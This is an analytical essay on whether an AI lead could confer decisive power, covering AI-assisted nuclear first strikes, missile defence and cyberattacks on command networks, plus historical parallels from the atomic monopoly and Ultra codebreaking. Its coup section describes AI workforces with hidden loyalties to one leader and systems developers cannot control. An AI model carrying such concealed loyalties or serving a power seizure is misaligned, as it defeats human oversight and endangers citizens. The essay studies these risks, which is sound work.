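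The American navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s is a partial precedent. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But according to Winter-Levy, the tracking was never good enough to make a disarming strike possible.

Defenders can respond in many ways, some of them cheap. They can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines underwater, or keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, argues that AI would also help the side hiding its submarines, for example by controlling underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

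AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese nuclear missiles. Winter-Levy notes that intelligence agencies already have more images than their analysts can examine, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training a model. An attacker that doesn't know a launcher's exact position can bombard the whole area where it might be. If AI halves that area, the attacker needs roughly half as many warheads.

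Mobile missile launchers can hide in tunnels or under netting, move at night or beneath cloud, and travel among decoys. The radar satellites Pimpale describes would see through darkness and cloud, but a tunnel would still hide a launcher and a good decoy would still pass for one. Edward Geist of RAND argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy is not sure that it is impossible.

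### Missile defence

A missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defence has to detect the launch, predict the missile's path, tell real warheads from decoys, and hit them. AI could improve path prediction and decoy detection, and might help engineers design lighter interceptors. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

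Missile defence is most useful to a country that strikes first. Even a system that could not stop a full salvo might stop the few missiles a rival had left after a surprise attack, so an imperfect defence can still frighten that rival.

One argument against this route is that engineers need examples of decoys to train a system to recognise them, and rivals can hide their decoys or behave misleadingly in tests. A national missile defence would also take years to build, and rivals would be able to see it being built. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

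States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. This might preserve deterrence, but it would greatly increase the risk of theft or accident.

### Disrupting command networks

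An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help with this, and the hardest to assess. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, and AI might find flaws in some of them. Even a short delay in the order would give the attacker more time to find submarines and launchers.

States protect these networks with backup systems, varied software, and bunkers as deep as 700 metres. They also keep important computers disconnected from outside networks, which is called air-gapping. Weisiger says that AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. The Stuxnet computer worm did reach Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection, but an attacker who needs everything to work at once can't depend on an occasional success. Such an attacker also can't rehearse on the real network without appearing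 to start a war.

Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Fearon adds that a network can be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

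Fearon admits he has no answer if AI can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He also complains that discussion becomes pointless once people are free to imagine any capability that physics allows. That is a reasonable complaint about how people argue, but it isn't evidence about what AI will be able to do.

### Why a 95 per cent effective strike may still deter the attacker

Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, wrote in her summary that even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. For example, if an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target, independently of the others, a hypothetical arsenal of 600 warheads would have 30 left on average.

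| Target | Number | Warheads on each | Average surviving warheads | Chance of destroying all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines at sea | 4 | 50 | 10 | 81% |
| Mobile launchers | 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Silos | 100 | 3 | 15 | 0.6% |
| Whole arsenal | 204 | | 30 | 1 in 35,000 |

On average, 30 warheads survive. If missile defence stops 80 per cent of those, six still get through, which is enough to destroy several cities. The attacker could also do much worse than average, because there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives with its 50 warheads. Winter-Levy says a real submarine could carry as many as 200.

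But "95 per cent effective" could also describe a strike that depends entirely on one tracking system, which has a 95 per cent chance of working perfectly and a 5 per cent chance of failing completely. The average number of surviving warheads is still 30, but the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of facing no retaliation and a 5 per cent chance of facing all 600. A desperate leader might take that bet, but would have to trust the 95 per cent figure. Fearon doubts that even AGI could produce a reliable figure for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test.

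Nuclear strategists disagree about how much a partly successful strike is worth. The dominant academic view is that it is worth little, because the surviving weapons would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If they are right, AI could increase a country's bargaining power long before a disarming strike became possible, because its threats to escalate would be more believable.

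### Weisiger's reply

Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AGI to bring real military advantages, but thinks people exaggerate the benefit of having it first. One reason is that good opponents are unpredictable. If a general tosses a coin to choose between two routes, even a perfect intelligence will guess wrong half the time. Germany defeated France in 1940 by misleading the Allies about its main attack, but if they had realised sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might have found the same plan, and it would still have been a gamble. (Surveillance weakens this argument, because an army that can see the enemy moving has less need to predict where it will go.)

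Opponents also adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple netting. Any weapon that works well becomes a target, and modern firepower is so heavy that an army using AGI would constantly have to replace its equipment. Its success could then depend more on how much its factories can produce than on the AGI's intelligence.

Even a decisive battlefield victory may not produce the political result the winner wanted. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it preferred. Weisiger thinks AI propaganda might make occupation harder, since people would suspect that any message favouring the occupier was AI-generated.

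His reply is most convincing when the less advanced side still has a capable modern army. He accepts that unprepared armies fare badly against elite ones, citing the Iraq War. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that AI could open a gap of that kind between great powers, so part of their disagreement is about how large the gap would be rather than how war works.

### If military hardware became ten times cheaper

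Pimpale's argument counts against Weisiger's point about resupply. He predicts that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. If so, the leader could easily replace its losses and afford the satellites, drones and interceptors that a disarming strike would require.

He relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins the spending contest. If AI reduced the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile's cost stayed the same, the defender would win.

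That is a hundredfold reduction, though. The tenfold reduction he predicts would cut the interceptor's cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the rival could regain its advantage by adding cheap decoys.

Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold figure is also incomplete, because he gives reasons to expect large savings but no calculation that arrives at a factor of ten. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 per cent. The other 31 to 51 per cent is the cost of producing what they sell. If AI made all the research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and three. A tenfold fall would require production costs to drop by two-thirds to four-fifths as well. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of this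 drop. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings on military equipment because it involves more paperwork and security.

Pimpale's scenario also requires the rival's costs to stay high while the leader builds a worldwide network of satellites and drones. A rival one year behind in AI should get most of the same savings a year later, probably before the network is finished. The scenario therefore depends on a lasting lead, or on a rival that can't use its own AI to make cheap weapons.

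Even if the claim about costs is right, Weisiger's political argument still holds when the aim is to govern another country. It is weaker when the aim is coercion, because a state that could disarm its rival might get what it wanted without an occupation.

### Gradual and abrupt advantage

Whether a milestone could decide who holds power depends largely on how suddenly the advantage arrives. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), argues that if AI improves gradually as developers use more resources, a country that is behind has time to respond and little reason to attack. If AI improves abruptly, a country that waits may find itself defenceless, so it has a stronger motive to strike first. The paper also describes "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. A milestone in one of these areas could matter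 militarily even if the AI were far from AGI.

A small improvement in AI can also have an abrupt military effect. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap, a move that looks attractive to an opponent who doesn't think far enough ahead. If the danger becomes visible only 12 decisions ahead, improving a planning system's foresight from eight decisions to 11 makes no difference, but improving it from 11 to 12 reveals the trap. A country whose system had reached 12 could set such traps for a rival still at 11.

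Pruet and colleagues also imagine AI speeding up undersea-sensing research tenfold from 2030. By 2040, researchers would have made as much progress as they would have in a century at the old rate, before the last of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

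Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a usable advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. The result can depend on how the leader gains its advantage, as two examples with invented figures show. Suppose new software lets the leader find mobile launchers reliably within four months. Its rival takes three months to notice and six more to build dummies and change its routines, which leaves the leader five months to act. Now suppose the leader needs a satellite network that takes six years to build. The rival sees the first launches after a year and needs two more years to respond, so it is ready three years before the network is.

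Software that analyses existing images is therefore more dangerous in this respect than a huge construction programme, because it is faster and harder for outsiders to see. But the leader would have little time to check that the software worked. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe that an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, and be certain enough to attack. Some analysts also expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

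### Seizing power within a state

Nuclear deterrence does not protect citizens from their own government, so an AI system that could not defeat a foreign power might still determine who rules at home.

Rulers need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and both sometimes refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops would not attack the crowds defending the Russian parliament. If AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials, a small group that controlled those systems could rule without other people's cooperation.

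According to Fearon's summary, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) warns that a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project might create an AI workforce loyal only to that person. The loyalty could be hard to detect, and the workforce might control armies of robots and drones. Katzke and Futerman add that a system strong enough to dominate foreign powers would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. They think a race to build such a system makes this more likely, because governments would work quickly and secretly, without consulting the public.

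AI could make a coup easier without replacing everyone involved. Suppose that a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that the plot stays secret is under 1 per cent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 50, that chance rises to 78 per cent.

A lead over foreign rivals matters less when the question is who holds power within a country. If a group gained sole control of its country's most powerful AI, a foreign competitor that built an equally good system six months later would do little to protect the country's citizens from that group.

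One reply is that a capability milestone would not by itself replace an army or a civil service. Fearon points out that building even a brilliantly designed drone swarm requires factories, production processes, and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Many of those people would have a chance to object, but they might see nothing to object to, since governments could have ordinary reasons for automating each office and military unit. If the systems had secret loyalties, the danger would become obvious only when someone exploited those loyalties.

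The plotters would also need AI that reliably obeyed them. If developers can't control their most capable systems, plotters can't count on them either. A deliberate seizure of power is then less likely, but only because nobody controls the systems, which is also dangerous. Better methods of making AI obey its owners would reduce that danger but could make a seizure of power more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power suggests another defence, which is to limit what any one system may do. For example, a country could have different organisations run the AI used by its army, police and courts, and let outsiders inspect each system for hidden loyalties. This could work well against a rogue company or general, but would work less well against a head of government with the authority to appoint the inspectors and merge the systems.

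People might also resist after a seizure of power, as they did in the countries Weisiger discusses. He doubts that any message, even one skilfully written by an AI, can persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. But a ruler whose machines did the work of soldiers and officials would have less need to persuade them. A group that had seized power in its own country would also have much more to lose by giving up than the United States had in Afghanistan, which it could leave once the war no longer seemed worth fighting.

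## The atomic bomb and the American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, only the United States had a weapon with which a single aircraft could destroy a city. After Hiroshima, it was clear that the capability was real and who had it. The American monopoly is one of the clearest historical cases of a capability milestone followed by a long lead.

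### How unusual the bomb was

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last major update 2020), from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, looked for sudden leaps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a machine produced 600 units five years ago, output had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new model produces 800, the new model has made 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early. The investigation called anything at least ten years early a discontinuity, and anything at least a hundred years early a large one.

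The first atomic bombs were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per unit of weight. In the thousand years before 1945, that power rose about fourfold, or two doublings, according to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best earlier explosive. That is about 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and gives a figure of about 7,000 years.

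The survey found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, but many were in trends too patchy for a leap to be surprising. Only ten events caused a large leap that clearly broke with an established trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such leap. These counts overstate how common such leaps are, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain them.

The results also depend on judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that researchers decided by eye where each trend began and what shape it had. For example, the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if growth was already accelerating towards a limit in the late 1860s, as the data on warships suggest.

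A large leap can have little strategic effect. The Great Eastern lost money for years. The Paris Gun, another of the ten events, was a German cannon of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Penicillin mattered far more than either but caused no discontinuity in any of the syphilis trends the researchers measured.

Even the atomic bomb was a leap only by some measures. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. The atomic bomb changed strategy by increasing the damage one aircraft could do. A single bomber destroyed Hiroshima, whereas burning much of Tokyo in March 1945 had taken about 280.

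### If the bomb had come three months later

Suppose President Roosevelt had approved the bomb project three months later than he did in 1941, and every later step had slipped by the same amount. The first bomb would have fallen in November 1945. This small change would have left the war as it was until August. Stalin had promised to attack Japan within about three months of Germany's defeat, so the Soviet attack would still have happened, perhaps a few days later than it did.

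Historians disagree about whether the bombing of Hiroshima alone would have made Japan surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria early on 9 August, and the United States bombed Nagasaki later that morning. Japan's six most senior leaders split evenly that day over what terms to demand, and the emperor decided that night in favour of surrender.

Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Soviet attack mattered more than the bomb in Japan's decision to surrender. Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would help them negotiate a peace, and they were still waiting for its answer after Hiroshima. The attack ended that hope and raised the prospect of a Soviet occupation. Hasegawa thinks Japan would probably have surrendered before 1 November, the planned date of the American invasion, even without the atomic bombs.

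In 1998, Sadao Asada gave the bomb more weight. The emperor told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the war had to end. The bomb also let the army save face by blaming its defeat on enemy science rather than enemy soldiers. Asada thought that without the bomb, Japan might still have been fighting on 1 November.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study, concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the atomic bomb, Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. Barton Bernstein later showed that much of the testimony the survey's own staff had collected from Japanese officials suggested otherwise.

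On all these accounts, Japan would have been defeated without the bomb, though the date of its surrender was less certain. It had lost most of its navy, and a blockade was cutting off its food and fuel. A few more weeks of war would have killed a great many people and might also have changed who governed parts of Asia. American officers chose the 38th parallel as the dividing line in Korea in mid-August 1945, but American troops didn't arrive until 8 September. If Japan had held out until October, the Soviet army could probably have occupied the whole peninsula. Stalin also asked for the northern half of Hokkaido, one of Japan's main islands, and gave up the idea after Truman refused. A longer war might have given him a chance to take it, though the Soviet navy was poorly equipped for a large landing.

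The most lasting effect of a three-month delay may well have been in Korea, which is rarely mentioned in arguments about the bomb.

### Whether the monopoly could have brought lasting dominance

A reasonable test of dominance is whether the United States could have used war or threats to make the Soviet Union give up its bomb programme permanently. For most of the monopoly, the United States had few bombs. The table compares the American stockpile with the number of bombs military planners wanted.

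| Year | American bombs | Plan for an air attack on the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | |
| 1946 | 9 | |
| 1947 | 13 | Broiler: 34 bombs on 24 cities |
| 1948 | 50 | Trojan: 133 bombs on 70 cities |
| 1949 | about 170 | Offtackle: 220 bombs on 104 cities |

The figure for 1946 may be too high. Only four bombs remained after that summer's tests in the Pacific, according to a count that AI Impacts cites.

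These bombs were also hard to use. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it took 39 men more than two days to assemble one. The crew then had to lower it into a pit, roll the bomber over the top and hoist the bomb inside. Until the end of 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry the bomb, and they all belonged to one group in New Mexico. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, who had just taken over the American bomber force, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio. He recalled that no crew completed the mission as planned.

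A successful attack might still not have won the war. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied the plan to drop 133 bombs. It estimated that, if every bomb exploded on target, the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East.

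The Soviet Union's main deterrent was its army, and the United States had sent most of its own soldiers home. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think that in a war the Soviet Union would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They estimate Soviet deaths in the millions and allied deaths in the hundreds of thousands or more, though they admit they have no clear reference for these estimates.

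Some influential people wanted to use or threaten force anyway. LeMay and fellow generals Henry Arnold and Carl Spaatz argued for preventing a Soviet bomb by force. The military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept international control of atomic energy or lose its atomic facilities. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. One audience member remembered him calling for a nuclear attack.

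The lack of means usually cited to explain American restraint was partly the country's own choice. In August 1945 the army expected to produce about three bombs a month. At that rate, it would have had 84 by the end of 1947 instead of 13. Production slowed after the war as scientists went home and the government turned to other things. Weakness alone does not explain why the United States failed to exploit the bomb, which the political scientist George Quester treats as a puzzle in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000).

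If the United States had built three bombs a month without slowing down, it would have had 144 by August 1949, close to the 133 that Harmon's committee considered. If the committee was right, that would not have been enough to force a surrender. The United States would also have needed to keep a large army in Europe, but voters and soldiers wanted the troops home.

Destroying the Soviet bomb programme would have required far fewer bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Soviet atomic facilities were widely dispersed and American planners had very little intelligence about targets. Building more bombs would not have solved that problem. Threatening Soviet cities might have avoided the need to find the facilities, but Stalin could have responded by threatening Western Europe.

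The bomb was disappointing as a diplomatic tool. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to help him negotiate with the Soviet Union, and came to support international control when it didn't. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent bombers to Britain, but Stalin kept up the blockade for another ten months. The monopoly may have had more influence on the United States. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, argue that it let the country put off hard choices about military policy because it seemed to offer victory without another great mobilisation.

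The argument that the United States was weak holds up well for 1946 and 1947, but less well for each year after that. The American monopoly ended in 1949, before the country had built much of the military power that the bomb made possible. Its advantage in deployed weapons kept growing afterward, and by 1953 it had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had roughly 120.

### If the Soviet test had come in 1953

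In September 1948 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union might test an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and probably would by mid-1953. The test came about ten months before the earliest date. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how nearly everyone overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take, and how the people with the most access to secret information often made the worst estimates.

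General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that a Soviet programme working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years. Unlike most other forecasters, he knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. A shortage of uranium did slow the Soviet programme, but the ore turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it, and Stalin was willing to impoverish his own people to build the factories. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz gave less weight to such obstacles and predicted in 1946 that another country could have a bomb in about five years.

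Many forecasters said in 1945 that the Soviet Union would become a nuclear power in "five years", and they were still saying "five years" in 1948. They rarely specified whether they meant a first test, a working reactor or a useful stockpile, so they could agree on a number while predicting different things.

The estimates also left out espionage. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied its design. The Americans also published some useful information in an official report on the project, which Groves approved in August 1945. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

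The historian David Holloway estimates that without spies the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. A four-year delay, to 1953, would require a much bigger change to history, probably including the loss of some Soviet uranium, such as the stocks that Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945. The delays from losing the spies and the uranium would not simply add up, because the Soviets were working on the design and the fuel at the same time. If the design had been two years late and the fuel one year late, the bomb would have been two years late.

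If the Soviet Union had first tested an atomic bomb in 1953 instead of 1949, the American hydrogen bomb would probably have come later. The 1949 test prompted Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Some American physicists already wanted to build one, so the United States would probably have built it anyway.

The Korean War might have come later too, or not at all. According to a Soviet record of their talks in spring 1950, Stalin told the North Korean leader Kim Il-sung that the Soviet bomb made American intervention less likely. But he also had other reasons for confidence, since the Communists had won in China and American troops had left South Korea. Both would have been true without a Soviet bomb, so it is hard to say whether its absence would have changed his mind.

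Four more years of monopoly would have been worth more to the United States than the first four. More efficient designs had already sped up production in 1948, so the country would probably have had hundreds of bombs by 1953, even without the Soviet test and the Korean War as reasons to build more. A shortage of bombs would by then no longer have been a good explanation for American restraint.

That does not mean the United States would have attacked. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. Without that shock, Americans might have remained complacent and let the second four years go by much like the first. (Zaidi and Dafoe say that Truman briefly considered a strike after the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of 1953, but Eisenhower was president by then.)

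The Soviet Union would probably have had a secure second-strike capability by the 1970s with or without the delay. The delay would have mattered most in the crises of the early 1950s, and would have had lasting effects mainly if one of those crises had led to a different war.

### Why international control failed

The monopoly could also have ended by agreement. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start talks on controlling it. Roosevelt afterward thought Bohr might be a security risk. That September the science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and proposed sharing scientific information under international inspection.

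The most detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, largely the work of a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group thought inspectors could not reliably catch a country that was cheating, so it wanted a United Nations authority to own all the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread these plants among several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed.

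Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, changed the plan before presenting it in June 1946. He left mining to private companies and added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until the final stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban the bomb first and destroy existing stocks within three months, and each government would punish its own violators. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a refusal.

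Much of the argument was about the veto, which hardly mattered, because if a country had broken the treaty, the others could have gone to war whether or not it vetoed a resolution. The order of the steps was a more serious problem. The United States could have learned about Soviet uranium under Baruch's plan, then abandoned the agreement and kept its bombs, while Gromyko's plan would have required it to disarm before anyone had checked what the Soviet Union was doing. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets also argued that fair negotiations were impossible while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce other countries.

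A related problem was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where the Soviet atomic plants were, which it needed to know to launch a preventive strike.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure of the Baruch Plan was "overdetermined", meaning that the plan would have failed even without some of the causes. Each side distrusted the other, many American officials wanted to keep the bomb, and Stalin wanted his own. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Hindsight may have influenced his recollection, but Stalin's actions at the time support it. Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945, months before the Americans offered him anything.

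A better negotiator than Baruch would therefore probably have failed too. It is less clear whether some other small change could have led to success. Zaidi and Dafoe list several "distant counterfactuals" in which international control might have worked, and most would require a very different world, such as one where the two powers were equally strong. But the list also includes Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, which would have been a small change by the usual standards for counterfactuals, since he was 66 and fell seriously ill that October. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating. They would still have had to deal with an American government that had lost faith in control by the middle of 1946, so his death would have improved the odds without making success likely.

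A narrower form of control came later, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. If so, the American lead was itself an obstacle to agreement, because the Americans had an advantage to lose and the Soviets had reason to suspect any plan that would have kept them behind.

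### What carries over to AI

The atomic monopoly is a counterexample to the claim that whoever first has a revolutionary weapon will automatically dominate. But it can't show that nobody could turn such a lead into dominance because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, it is a single case and one large shock could have changed the outcome.

The survey of past leaps is only weak evidence about whether AI will produce one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, and finds no convincing reason to think AGI is more likely than other technologies to produce one. But the survey covered only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, with data ending in 2018 and 2012 respectively. AI Impacts also accepts that recursive self-improvement could look much like a discontinuity without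 technically being one, since each step would be only slightly faster than the last.

The survey also includes a real example of the kind of threshold effect that Pruet and colleagues imagine for AI. Aeroplanes improved gradually for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly that far. In 1919 one could, and it was about four times as fast as the best liner.

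The American lead in atomic weapons gave the United States little advantage at first because bombs were slow to make. By contrast, a company can copy a finished AI system almost immediately, although running many copies takes a lot of chips.

The same ease of copying could shorten an AI lead. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still needed years to build reactors to produce the plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished system and need only the chips to run it.

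American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days, and Truman announced the test within a month. Training an AI model leaves no such trace. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons gain little further strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which its strategic value levels off. Two countries with equally good AI might therefore feel less secure than two countries with nuclear-armed submarines.

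American patience is the hardest part of the case to apply to AI. One early war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and a government that thinks it has ten years has little reason to rush into a terrible war. If it expected to lose a lead in AI within six months, it would be under much more pressure to use that lead.

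## The Second World War: single breakthroughs, mobilisation, and how AI deployment differs

The atomic bomb came too late for the war against Germany, but both sides in that war had other secret technologies. British codebreaking probably shortened the war, though historians disagree about how much. The German V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, was just as remarkable technically but achieved very little. Many historians explain the Allied victory mainly by how many ships, aircraft and tanks the Allies could build, and how many of the enemy's they could destroy.

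### Codebreaking and the date of the Normandy landings

Ultra was the codename for intelligence obtained by breaking the more important enemy ciphers, including those of Germany's Enigma machines. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, used an electromechanical device called the bombe to work out the machines' settings, which changed daily. By early 1944 Bletchley had about 7,000 staff.

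The best-known estimate of Ultra's effect comes from Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In a talk at Cambridge, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993), he said that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. He had already gone through the argument step by step in a lecture at King's College London, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992).

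He starts from a small change to history, in which Bletchley fails. It could easily have failed, because its codebreakers relied on captured material and German operators' mistakes as well as mathematics.

Hinsley argues that only Ultra kept Rommel's army out of Egypt in the summer of 1942, chiefly by showing the British which supply ships to sink. Losing Egypt would have meant losing Malta too. The Allies would then have needed until at least the summer of 1944 to clear North Africa, a year longer than they took, and could not have landed in Normandy that June.

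The Allies could instead have abandoned the Mediterranean and prepared to invade France directly, but they needed ships to do that. In the four months to the end of June 1941, German submarines sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Bletchley broke the naval Enigma that June, which let the British steer convoys away from the submarines, and the average for the rest of the year fell to 120,000 tons a month. Allowing for the growing number of submarines, this saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. Ultra also contributed heavily to the final defeat of the submarines in 1943. Hinsley thinks that without it the Allies would have had to wait until 1946 to invade, and would then have faced finished coastal defences, jet aircraft and a new generation of submarines.

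A strength of the argument is that it covers both choices open to the Allies and reaches a long delay either way. The figure for the delay is less certain. Later in the same Cambridge talk, Hinsley put the extra time at two years, perhaps three and possibly four. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* gives his estimate as certainly one year and perhaps two. He never claimed that Ultra won the war, since he thought the combined strength of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would eventually have defeated Germany even without it.

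John Ferris, who wrote the official history of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks even the lower figure is too high. He told the BBC, in *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, that intelligence never wins a war on its own. In a CNN report republished by MyJoyOnline, he put the gain at several months and called anything more unrealistic. The historian Antony Beevor, writing in The New York Review of Books, doubts that anyone can measure the gain. He also points out that German codebreakers often read British naval codes, so some of Ultra's value at sea came from offsetting Germany's own codebreaking.

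Hinsley is least convincing about what would have happened while the Allies waited. The United States would still have had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. When someone in his Cambridge audience raised this, he replied that proper counterfactual history can't really take such a thing into account, though he thought there was a good chance the Allies would have used it on Germany. But the bomb project didn't depend on Ultra, so under the minimal-rewrite rule he has to keep the bomb in his counterfactual.

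The Soviet army would have kept advancing too. By the end of January 1945 it was about 40 miles from Berlin. Without a landing in France, Germany could have sent east many of the 58 divisions it was keeping in the west. That might have delayed the Soviets by many months, but it is hard to believe it would have stopped them until 1948.

Ferris is therefore probably closer to the truth than Hinsley about the length of the war. But if the Soviet Union had done most of the work of defeating Germany, Soviet troops would have been much further west when Germany surrendered, perhaps on the Rhine. Codebreaking may have affected who governed western Europe afterwards more than when Germany lost, and estimates of how much it shortened the war don't measure that effect.

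The value of the breakthrough also depended on how fast shipyards could build. The 1.5 million tons of shipping that Ultra saved in late 1941 was more than Britain built that entire year. By 1943 American yards were completing about a million tons a month, so the same saving would have equalled about six weeks of their output.

Ultra also did not help commanders who misread it or lacked the forces to act on it. The British general on Crete had detailed warning of the German plan to attack in May 1941, but he expected the main assault to come by sea and lost to troops who came by air. Hinsley credits the British success at El Alamein in October 1942 less to Ultra than to the British advantage of about five to one in tanks and in the air.

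### The V-2

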